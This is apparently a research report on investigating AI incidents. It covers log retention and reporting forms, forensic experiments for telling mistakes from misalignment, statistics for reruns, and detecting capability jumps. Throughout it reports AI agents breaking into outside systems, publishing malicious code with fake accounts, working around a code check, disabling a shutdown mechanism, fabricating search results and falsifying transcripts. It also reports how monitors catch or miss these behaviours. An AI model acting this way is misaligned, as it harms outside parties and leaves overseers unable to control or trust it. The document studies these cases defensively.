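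The summer's incidents all happened in tests run by the developers and AISI, which involved no customers. Developers can keep complete records of such tests for years with little risk to users' privacy. The logs can still contain personal data, because an agent that breaks into a company may copy the company's customer files into the transcript. The developer should store those parts separately, restrict access to them, and agree with the company when to delete them.

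The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a slow attack could take longer to notice. The oldest incident at Anthropic also went unnoticed for more than six months. The rules also don't specify fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation. Amendments have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

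The European Commission's code for advanced models sets a longer retention period of at least five years for information that a developer gathers to track and report serious incidents. It doesn't seem to require keeping every ordinary log in case an incident comes to light later. For logs of internal tests with tools, two years would be a reasonable minimum, and anyone who suspects an incident should be able to stop deletion immediately.

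A company can protect trade secrets by limiting who reads its records, so secrecy is a weak reason not to keep them. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company stores from the information it discloses, and suggest different levels of detail for the public, for people reproducing the incident and for courts. An access agreement can then include permission to open the full record. In the public version, a rare combination of industry, tool and type of harm could identify a company even without its name, so the researchers recommend broad categories that each contain several incidents. An attacker might also cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information in its report.

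### What existing forms collect

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's reporting form, which has 29 fields. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Perset and her colleagues built the form from 88 possible fields in four existing sources, including two incident databases and a portal for product recalls. Such databases hold no activity logs, so this method was unlikely to produce a field for logs.

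The EU form for advanced models is closer to what an investigator needs. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists the same nine items as the Commission's code. The first seven belong in an initial report, due within days, and the analysis of causes can follow later.

| What an investigation needs | OECD form | EU form for advanced models |
|---|---|---|
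| Model version | Optional | Required |
| Prompt | No field | Inputs, as part of the analysis of causes |
| Reasoning | No field | No separate item |
| Actions and times | Description; date optional | Start and end dates; chain of events |
| Tool results, snapshots and network traffic | Could go under supporting material | A description of the available material |
| Links between agents | Optional field for interaction between AI systems | No separate item |
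| Safeguards in force | No field | Failed or circumvented safeguards, as part of the analysis of causes |
| Human interventions | Optional field for the system's maximum autonomy | No separate item |
| Means of replay | Optional steps to reproduce the incident | No separate item |

Much of the difference comes from the forms' purposes. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report an incident, including members of the public who have never seen a system prompt. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that governments may want further details from people with privileged access. The EU form is for developers, who have the logs, but it requires them only to describe the material that shows the model's involvement. A regulator could therefore learn that a transcript exists without receiving it. A developer that lacks some of the information can say so in the report, but that doesn't help anyone find the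 cause.

The EU form could be much more useful to investigators if it had an extra section for each log's location, the period it covers, its planned deletion date and its latest fingerprint. The developer would reveal no prompts or trade secrets, and an investigator who obtained the log months later could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it since the report. Investigators still couldn't detect changes made before the report unless the developer had already been sending fingerprints to an outside organisation.

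## Which studies of an incident can be designed in advance?

Investigators can design most of the experiments on an agent's motives before they know what the agent has done, then fill in the details from the transcript. After almost any incident, they will want to know whether the agent understood that it was doing something it shouldn't, how often it would do it again, and whether other models would do the same.

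| Step | What investigators can write in advance | What they add after the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the timeline | Which moments to mark, such as the first boundary crossed, the decision to act and the harm | The position of each moment in the transcript |
| List rival explanations | A standard list | Explanations that the transcript suggests |
| Derive a prediction from each | Which edit should change the behaviour, and by how much | The wording of the edit |
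| Resample | The definition of the harmful act and the number of reruns | The exact model and starting points |
| Make counterfactual edits | Standard edits about ownership, permission and ways to give up | Text that fits the case |
| Measure how common the behaviour is | A sampling rule for old transcripts and a set of simulated tasks | A simulation of the incident |
| Test newer models | The same tasks and scoring for every model | The models in use by then |

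### Mistake or misalignment?

The central question in model forensics is whether a bad action was a mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a mistake as harm that an AI system caused without realising it. Misalignment means that the system knowingly went against its user's intent. The fix depends on the answer. If an agent deletes monitoring code because it thinks the code is slowing things down, a filter that requires human approval for deletions should be enough, but an agent that wanted to escape monitoring would look for a way round it.

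The essay's most detailed example concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a software library and save its changes. The check found many old errors and blocked the save. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by working around the check. It used a workaround in 13% of runs, and often wrote in its chain of thought that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

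The researchers first tested whether Kimi meant to take the shortcut. If it was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say that another person in the same position needn't fix the errors, but it never did.

They then tested whether Kimi knew the user would object. A model that knew might try to hide the shortcut, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. A narrow review would miss it. Kimi didn't choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work.

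The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong. Kimi might have suspected a test or found the choice of review confusing, or it might have been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, applies the same two steps in six simulated settings. The researchers read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then changed the setting to test them. Nobody knows a model's true motive, so they trusted an explanation only when several independent experiments supported it.

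Two other cases in the essay look more alarming but had benign causes. In one, models working through maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to. Confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown caused this apparent self-preservation, which stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown came first. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had taken the planted text for a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore.

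Cases like these are a good reason to test the innocent explanation, but Anthropic's withdrawn account from July shows the danger of assuming it. The Anthropic incidents also show that the two definitions don't cover every case. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its targets were simulated, so by its own account it had made a mistake. But when Anthropic showed the results to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence after about 1% of its actions. It could work out where it was, but it never checked systematically.

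Anthropic calls this recklessness, and says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A plan should allow "reckless" as a third finding. Otherwise investigators could spend weeks arguing over whether Mythos 5 "really knew". How it behaves under different evidence is easier to measure and probably matters more for the repair.

### From the timeline to predictions

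Investigators can use the timeline to decide where to restart the agent. Mythos 5's most serious run at Anthropic had 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at action 30 and settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69, but it didn't publish the malicious package until around action 1,400. An investigator who restarted the model just before publication would be studying a model that had already pursued the plan for more than 1,300 actions. Anthropic chose to restart it at action 58, when it was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit.

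For a very long transcript, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests something like a binary search. Investigators resample from the middle, see whether the model already behaves badly there, and then move to the middle of the earlier or later half. Eleven rounds are enough to narrow 1,881 actions to one, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. This works only if the tendency rises steadily, which Mythos 5's did not always do. The share of its answers that acknowledged real-world effects was near zero late in the run, then jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the earlier history.

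The list of explanations should start with the possibility that a different agent caused the damage. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that treats whether an AI system caused the event, and if so what triggered it, as a separate forensic question. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four runs attacked the same company, and the model found accounts there that other AI agents had probably left.

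Each remaining explanation should predict something that the others don't. The table lists five explanations for an attack on an outsider, along with the results Anthropic later got. Someone could have written down all five explanations in advance.

| Explanation | Prediction | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent thinks the target is simulated | It will stop when it sees signs that the target is real | Mythos 5 showed no clear change until the evidence was unambiguous |
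| The agent thinks it has permission | It will stop when a notice forbids access | Opus 4.7 engaged with the target in 23% of reruns, down from 69% |
| The agent sees no permitted way to give up | It will give up if the instructions offer a way | The internal research model gave up in every rerun from the point where it lost its target |
| The agent is carrying on with what it has started | A reminder of the rules will work less well a few turns later | Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns straight after a reminder, but in 40% three turns later |
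| Training did too little to discourage the behaviour | A version with more training on limits will do it less | Mythos 5's average score for biased reasoning was 4.1 out of 10, against 2.8 for a version with more such training |

### What the counterfactual edits showed

The experiment at action 67 is the best model for a future plan. In about 11% of unedited reruns, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real. When Anthropic added evidence that the target was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, the figure rose to 88%. The model still continued to act outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without the evidence.

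The rise from 11% to 88% shows that the model had noticed the edit. Without that rise, the unchanged behaviour might only mean that the model had overlooked a certificate. The result counts against a simple mistake, because a model that was attacking by mistake should have attacked less once it suspected that the target was real. When Anthropic then added a line stating outright that the server was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

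Opus 4.7 responded to different edits. It already treated its target as a real company, so adding a record showing that the business was years old made no difference (the rate was 69% of reruns before and 67% after). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases were harmless, such as reading public pages. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The same bad action therefore had different causes in the two models. A filter that reminds agents which systems are real might help a little with Mythos 5 but would not help with Opus 4.7.

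Every edit needs a neutral one for comparison, because adding any text can change what a model does. When Anthropic replayed the moment when its internal research model had backed off from a real company, the model backed off again in 5.5% of reruns. Inserting a sentence into the model's own reasoning asserting that the situation was real raised this to 100%, but inserting a neutral sentence also raised it, to 14%. An investigator who tried only one sentence and saw 14% might have credited its content, when the interruption alone could have caused the change.

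Testing one edit at a time can also mislead. In *why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson studied Kimi K2.5 as it improved a funding email for a company whose technology helped a government track an ethnic minority. The model added warnings for investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the documents cut this to 35%, the largest effect of any single edit. The reason the model gave most often wasn't the one with the largest effect. It took several edits together to bring the rate to about 3%. A plan should therefore reserve some reruns for combinations, starting with the two or three strongest edits.

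A deeper problem with resampling is that the model inherits everything it did before the restart. Anthropic's reminder experiment suggests that this history strongly influences the model, because three turns of its own activity were enough to undo much of the effect of a clear instruction. Aditya and Gerson found an extreme case in DeepSeek R1, which deceived its users partly to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it. Investigators should therefore run some tests from the beginning as well as from the middle.

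Runs are harder to compare when tasks are long. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) argues that clean comparisons are rarely possible in realistic settings, because each run encounters different pages and results. This argument is mainly about tracing a behaviour to particular computations inside the model, which requires closely matched runs. Comparing how often a model attacks under two versions of a notice doesn't require such close matching, but those reruns also diverge after a few actions. Short reruns give the cleanest comparison, and longer ones show whether the effect lasts.

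### How common is it, and do newer models do it?

Resampling one transcript shows how a model behaves at that point in that incident. To find out how common the behaviour is, Anthropic ran each model 150 times in its simulated hacking test. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did anything on a list that included faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. The share of severely harmful runs was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

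The newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 was an outlier, and its successors seem to have only returned to roughly the range of the older models, Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). If Anthropic had compared only the latest model with the one in the incident, the result would have looked like steady progress.

Anthropic also had other models continue the original transcripts for one turn. Opus 5 always declined to go ahead on Mythos 5's transcript but almost always went ahead on the internal research model's. A plan should therefore require several transcripts and separate results for each.

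In its own replays of the July incident, published on 23 October, AISI found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people were simulated.

On the same day, Anthropic published a companion assessment that examines the most serious transcript in depth and the other eight separately. It calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had designed the test, so they had different reasons to be lenient. Their agreement that Mythos 5 behaved badly is therefore stronger evidence than either report alone.

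AISI and Anthropic seem to agree less about why newer models did better. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes a disagreement over whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often identified the setting as a test. In Anthropic's hacking simulation, the two newer models classified the setting as fake less often than Mythos 5 did. These results may differ because one simulation was more realistic than the other. The two organisations could have checked this if they had agreed beforehand on a common set of replays.

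Anthropic also tested one possible cause in training. It had removed some tasks that taught the model to accept failure, partly because of weak evidence that they made it lazy. After the incidents, it resumed training from a version saved midway through, using a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model showed less biased reasoning than the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake, though it still hasn't found a single root cause. The experiment depended on having the intermediate version, so a plan should name which versions to keep.

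### What a simulated replay cannot show

In every severely harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model said that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of these runs for Mythos 5, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but thought the people were bots or actors. The model was right about the parts it considered fake, because the test was a simulation. No replay of this kind can show how often a model would attack people it firmly believed were real.

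Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat bad behaviour as important evidence when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 wrote much the same thing while attacking real systems. A model can make this claim whether or not it is true, so the claim isn't a reason to discount the behaviour.

Replays also can't measure the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic's tests use an AI system that simulates the environment and tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates they produce are probably too high. Nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. The comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages, though Anthropic is cautious about the exact ranking.

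Finally, a replay can't recover what happened in the original run. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* cites the randomness of a model's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. If the model attacks in 45 of 100 reruns, investigators learn how likely an attack was, but they must still rely on the transcript to explain why the original run went as it did.

### How many runs are enough?

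A plan should state how large a difference the investigators want to detect, because this determines how many runs they need. Two other choices are conventional. With 5% significance, investigators accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. With 80% power, they have four chances in five of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For two rates p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of runs in each group is approximately:

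n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 80% and 30%, the average is 0.55, the numerator is about 3.58, and the denominator is 0.25. Dividing gives 14.3, so distinguishing the two rates requires a sample of 15 in each group.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | About 15 |
| 30% and 20% | About 293 |
| 5% and 1% | About 284 |
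| 33% and 31% | About 8,500 |

A test designed for small samples would need a few more than 15 runs. Anthropic's 150 runs per model were therefore more than enough to show that Mythos 5 was worse than its successors. But they were far too few to show whether Opus 5 (31%) is better than Mythos 5.1 (33%), and they don't quite establish that Opus 5 is worse than Opus 4.7 (22%).

The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 20% would take 586 runs of that length, or at least 5,860 hours of agent time. A sensible plan would use full runs only to detect large differences and use reruns of a few turns to detect smaller ones.

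Investigators also need a rule for when they see no harmful runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. With no harmful runs in 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked Hugging Face in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, with an error bar from roughly 26% to 52%, which is about what 50 runs would give. If Anthropic also ran each production model 50 times, any of them could still have a true attack rate of up to 6%. Among 1,200 agents, the number OpenAI had exchanging messages, a 6% rate would mean 72 attackers.

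### Runs that share artefacts

All these formulas assume that the runs are independent, meaning that if you already knew the underlying rate, seeing the result of one run wouldn't help you predict another. Runs that share artefacts such as accounts, files or messages break this assumption, as some did at AISI. If one agent posts a plan to misbehave and eight others follow it, nine runs contain misbehaviour, but there may have been only one independent decision to misbehave.

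Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If n runs fall into groups of m, and ρ measures how similar runs in the same group are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the effective number of runs is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For example, Anthropic measured biased reasoning by running 12 scenarios five times each, for 60 runs. If ρ were 0.5, these would carry as much information as 20 independent runs. Running the same 12 scenarios more times would add very little, and a thirteenth scenario would add more. Anthropic makes the same point about its follow-up questions, since answers from the same moment in a transcript were highly correlated.

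Dependence between decisions within a single run can matter even more. The internal research model backed off in 5.5% of reruns that lasted up to ten actions. If each stretch of ten actions gave a fresh 5.5% chance, about 68% of runs would have backed off within 200 actions (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). If the model's decisions were strongly correlated, most runs might never back off. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Investigators could find out by letting a few dozen reruns continue for 200 actions and counting how many back off.

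The usual remedy is to reset every machine, account and message board between runs. When the incident involves cooperation, however, resetting would remove what investigators want to study, so they would have to rerun whole groups of agents and count each group as one observation. Fifteen groups of 20 agents would then give 15 observations, not 300.

### What to preregister

Investigators can preregister the main questions, the definition of a harmful act, the standard edits, the number of runs and the rule for excluding broken runs. They should also say how large an effect would support an explanation. For example, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that a particular edit will change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It counts a claim as true if the rate moves by 50 points or more and as false if it moves by 15 or less. In one case, a model's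 mistake about a function depended on whether the function's inputs were named "max" and "min" or "a" and "b".

An incident plan could use the same thresholds and report any effect between 15 and 50 points as unresolved. The banner's effect on Opus 4.7, a drop of 46 points, would then count as unresolved. That may be too strict for a finding most people would accept, so a plan might set the upper threshold at 30 points. Either threshold is defensible if the investigators choose it before they see the data.

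They should also limit the number of main tests. With 20 independent tests at 5% significance and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Five main tests, each at 1%, would keep the overall chance just under 5%. They can still test other edits, but the report should label those results exploratory.

Some of the work has to stay exploratory, such as the follow-up that revealed the falsified transcripts at OpenAI. Reading the chain of thought is also exploratory, because its purpose is to suggest explanations nobody had thought of. If there are hundreds of transcripts, investigators can read half for ideas, register the new predictions and test them on the other half. Anthropic's three main incidents involved only six runs, which is too few to split. In such cases, investigators can read everything, register their predictions and test them on new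 reruns.

The plan also needs a rule for failed predictions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends concluding very little from them unless there is good reason to think the test would have detected a real effect. For example, before trusting the result from Kimi's choice of review, the researchers would want to see a model they knew was hiding something choose the narrow review. Investigators can prepare and try out such positive controls long before any incident.

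### Checking AI analysts against people

AI systems will do most of the reading, so a plan should include a test of their accuracy. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders and couldn't check all of their output by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict should be about equally strict in both. This holds only if the edit that distinguishes the conditions doesn't change how strict the grader is. Adding the notice "this server is real", for example, could make a grader judge the same action more harshly.

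Human coders can measure an AI analyst's errors directly. They can't read whole transcripts of several million tokens, so they should code short excerpts. Suppose the AI labels 10,000 excerpts and flags 600 as deceptive. The coders then read 200 of the flagged excerpts and 300 of the others, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's labels. If 150 of the 200 are deceptive, about 450 of the 600 flags are correct. If none of the 300 is deceptive, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of unflagged excerpts that are deceptive, or 94 missed cases among 9,400. The investigators can then report an estimate of roughly 450 to 540 deceptive excerpts instead of 600.

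The unflagged sample is easy to skip, because most of it will be dull, but without it nobody knows what the analyst missed.

Two people should code each excerpt separately, and the plan should report their agreement after correcting for chance. Cohen's kappa, which makes this correction, equals (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If each coder flags 5% of excerpts at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Observed agreement of 95% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.47, which suggests that the definition of deception needs work before anyone uses it to judge an AI analyst.

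The plan should also specify what the AI analyst can read. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% without it. But the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. Investigators should run the analyst both with and without the reasoning, and have people read the cases where the results differ.

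### Do these methods find the right answer?

In a real incident, nobody can look up the model's true motive, so the best evidence on methods for finding it comes from cases where researchers planted one. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective in 2025 and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to give answers that it expected the scoring system used in training to rate highly, even if users would not like them. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

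This result is encouraging for investigators with deep access, but it is weaker evidence for the value of that access than it seems. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least. The teams with training data also had an unusual advantage, because the data included documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. When Anthropic searched its real training records for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found only partial clues.

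The investigators at OpenAI had less access to the main model than even the losing team in the game, since they couldn't send it any messages. They did have its transcripts, which the teams didn't need because they had no incident to explain. The game therefore tests whether people can find a hidden objective, and only indirectly whether they can explain one bad action.

All four teams examined a model that did have a hidden behaviour, so the game also couldn't measure how often investigators report one that isn't there. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers much more material for practice, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and don't disclose it when asked. A fair test would mix such models with ordinary ones and not let the investigators know which are which.

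*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a test closer to a real incident. Two models are each supposed to repay a friend $500, but both send the money to someone whose email address differs from the friend's by one letter. One model is following secret instructions to do this. The other is trying to repay the friend, but researchers have changed the address everywhere in its records. Investigators then write a report on each model, and a judge decides whether the reports incriminate only the first. A team could take this test with each new generation of models, using the same templates and AI analysts it would use in an incident.

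## How could a surprising jump in capability be studied by a plan written in advance?

Unlike a break-in by an AI agent, a capability jump may have no time, place or victim. It may show up only as higher-than-expected test scores, spread over several models and many months. Researchers have to find out whether the jump is real before they ask what caused it.

Confirming a jump in capability can take a long time. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. In its first report, from March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, based on only six data points. *METR Time Horizons* says a later update confirmed the speed-up, with a new doubling time of about three and a half months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks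 AI progress, found a 90% speed-up in April 2024 on its own index and a 40% speed-up in October 2024 on METR's measure. Even with hindsight, the two measures give different dates and sizes for the jump.

### A trigger based on a trend

The simplest activation trigger compares each new score with a forecast from earlier ones. Researchers fit a straight line to the scores of n past models, so that the predicted score at time t is a + bt. They then calculate the prediction error, which is how far a new score would typically fall from the line if nothing had changed:

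prediction error = s √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance of past scores from the line, tᵢ is the date of past model i, and t̄ is the average of those dates. The last term grows as the forecast moves further from the old data. The standardised residual is then:

z = (observed score − predicted score) / prediction error

The protocol starts when z exceeds a preset value, such as 2 or 3, or after several moderate surprises in a row, such as three values above 1.

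Suppose a developer has released one model per quarter for two years, and the eight models scored 106, 106, 111, 117, 121, 123, 126 and 134. The best line through these invented scores is 100 + 4t, with t in quarters, and s is about 1.8. The next three models do better than the line predicts:

| Model | Predicted score | Prediction error | Observed score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 136 | 2.3 | 140 | 1.7 |
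| 10 | 140 | 2.5 | 147 | 2.8 |
| 11 | 144 | 2.7 | 154 | 3.8 |

With a threshold of 2, the protocol starts at model 10. With a threshold of 3, or the rule of three values above 1, it starts at model 11, a quarter later. The researchers have to keep the line fitted to only the first eight models. If they refitted it after every release, the new scores would pull it upwards, and the last z would be only 2.0.

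A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real jump. The table below assumes that scores are normally distributed around an accurately known trend, and that a real jump raises every later model's score by 1.5 prediction errors.

| Rule | Average number of models between false alarms | Average number of models before a real jump starts the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| One z above 2 | 44 | 3 |
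| One z above 2.5 | 161 | 6 |
| One z above 3 | 741 | 15 |
| Three in a row above 1 | 296 | 7 |

The rule of three works well here because it is almost as quick as a threshold of 2.5 and raises only a little over half as many false alarms.

In practice there would be more false alarms than this. With only eight past models, a developer can't estimate the trend or the normal variation precisely, so a threshold of 3 would give a false alarm about once in 83 models. Most developers also track many tests. Twelve tests on four models a year produce 48 values of z, so a threshold of 2 would give about one false alarm a year even if the trend were well known. A sensible plan would therefore have two stages. At a z of 2, the developer would save the old models, tools and training records, which is fairly cheap. The full study would start only at a z of 3, or after three moderate surprises.

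The trigger also fails if models become too capable for the test to measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, measured about 12. At the old doubling time of seven months, the forecast for that date would have been about 6.4 hours, so the measured value was almost double the forecast. But METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because the forecast of 6.4 hours lies inside that interval, a threshold of 2 would not have triggered the study.

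Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so a plan needs to specify who will add harder tasks and when.

### Six explanations and their tests

Once the jump looks real, researchers can test a standard list of explanations. Several may be true at once.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
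|---|---|---|
| Test items leaked into the training data | Write new items of equal difficulty after training has ended | The score drops back towards the trend on the new items |
| Better prompting or tools | Run the old and new models with both the old and new tools | The old model improves too |
| More compute | Plot scores against compute instead of date | The jump mostly disappears |
| Training aimed at the benchmark | Use unfamiliar tests of similar skills | The gain is much smaller there |
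| A real algorithmic advance | Train small models with the old and new methods, using equal compute | The new methods give higher scores |
| AI speeding up research | Randomly assign research tasks to be done with or without AI | Staff finish sooner with AI, and progress speeds up after they get better AI tools |

The test for *tools* shows why it is hard to divide up a jump. Suppose the old model scores 130 with the old tools and 136 with the new ones, while the new model scores 141 and 150. The total gain is 20 points, of which the tools account for 6 or 9, depending on which model gets them. The plan should commit researchers to reporting both figures. The test also requires a working copy of the old model, which the developer may have retired.

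Developers can increase *compute* by spending more on training a model or on running it. Epoch AI combines its capability trend with estimates of training compute to work out how much of the gain came from compute and how much from better software. For running costs, a reader commenting on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests a quick check of whether the cost of running models is doubling faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If it is, extra spending might explain the gain.

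When a developer keeps its compute secret, price can be a rough clue to a model's size. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times more than its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. He also considers whether its high scores were a fluke, or whether Anthropic had been behind and caught up.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's scoring above the company's internal trend to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its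 successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may cover different periods or models. Outsiders can't tell without the compute figures, so a plan should require the developer to provide them.

Epoch AI's data provide a useful test case for *training aimed at the benchmark*. Progress on three of its four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The fourth measure, an index built from a test called WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such tasks. But a test without tools would also miss any gain from better tool use, so this result alone can't distinguish that explanation from targeted training.

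To study *algorithmic advances*, a developer could copy the design used in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. A developer could combine its own old and new methods in the same way. The main weakness is that small models would not reveal an advance that helps only large ones.

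The hardest explanation to test is that AI sped up the research. Asking staff how much AI helps them is easy but unreliable. METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI would give much better evidence, but the experiment has to start before the jump, and few developers would want to withhold AI from their researchers for long. It also measures only the speed of individual tasks. If researchers write code three times faster but still wait as long for training runs to finish, overall progress may hardly change.

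### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, is the most thorough study so far of whether AI development has sped up at one company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and held about 15 interviews. The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which combines many tests into one score.

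METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, as two possible explanations for the difference.

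METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't fully check these judgements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

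Anthropic had already set a threshold for faster AI progress in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the company meets the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In the public version of a report in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic had not specified how to calculate the speedup, so people could argue about whether 1.97 meets the threshold.

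Others soon produced their own figures. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a one-off jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, or 1.69 times if the faster growth started ten weeks later. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that with public models alone, someone could argue for a one-off jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the growth rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

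The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), accepts the acceleration but doubts that AI assistance caused it. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-time benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, its progress should continue at its new speed. If AI is increasingly doing the research, progress should keep getting faster, and should also speed up again at other companies. Scores from a few more models might show which explanation is right, provided that somebody writes down the predictions now.

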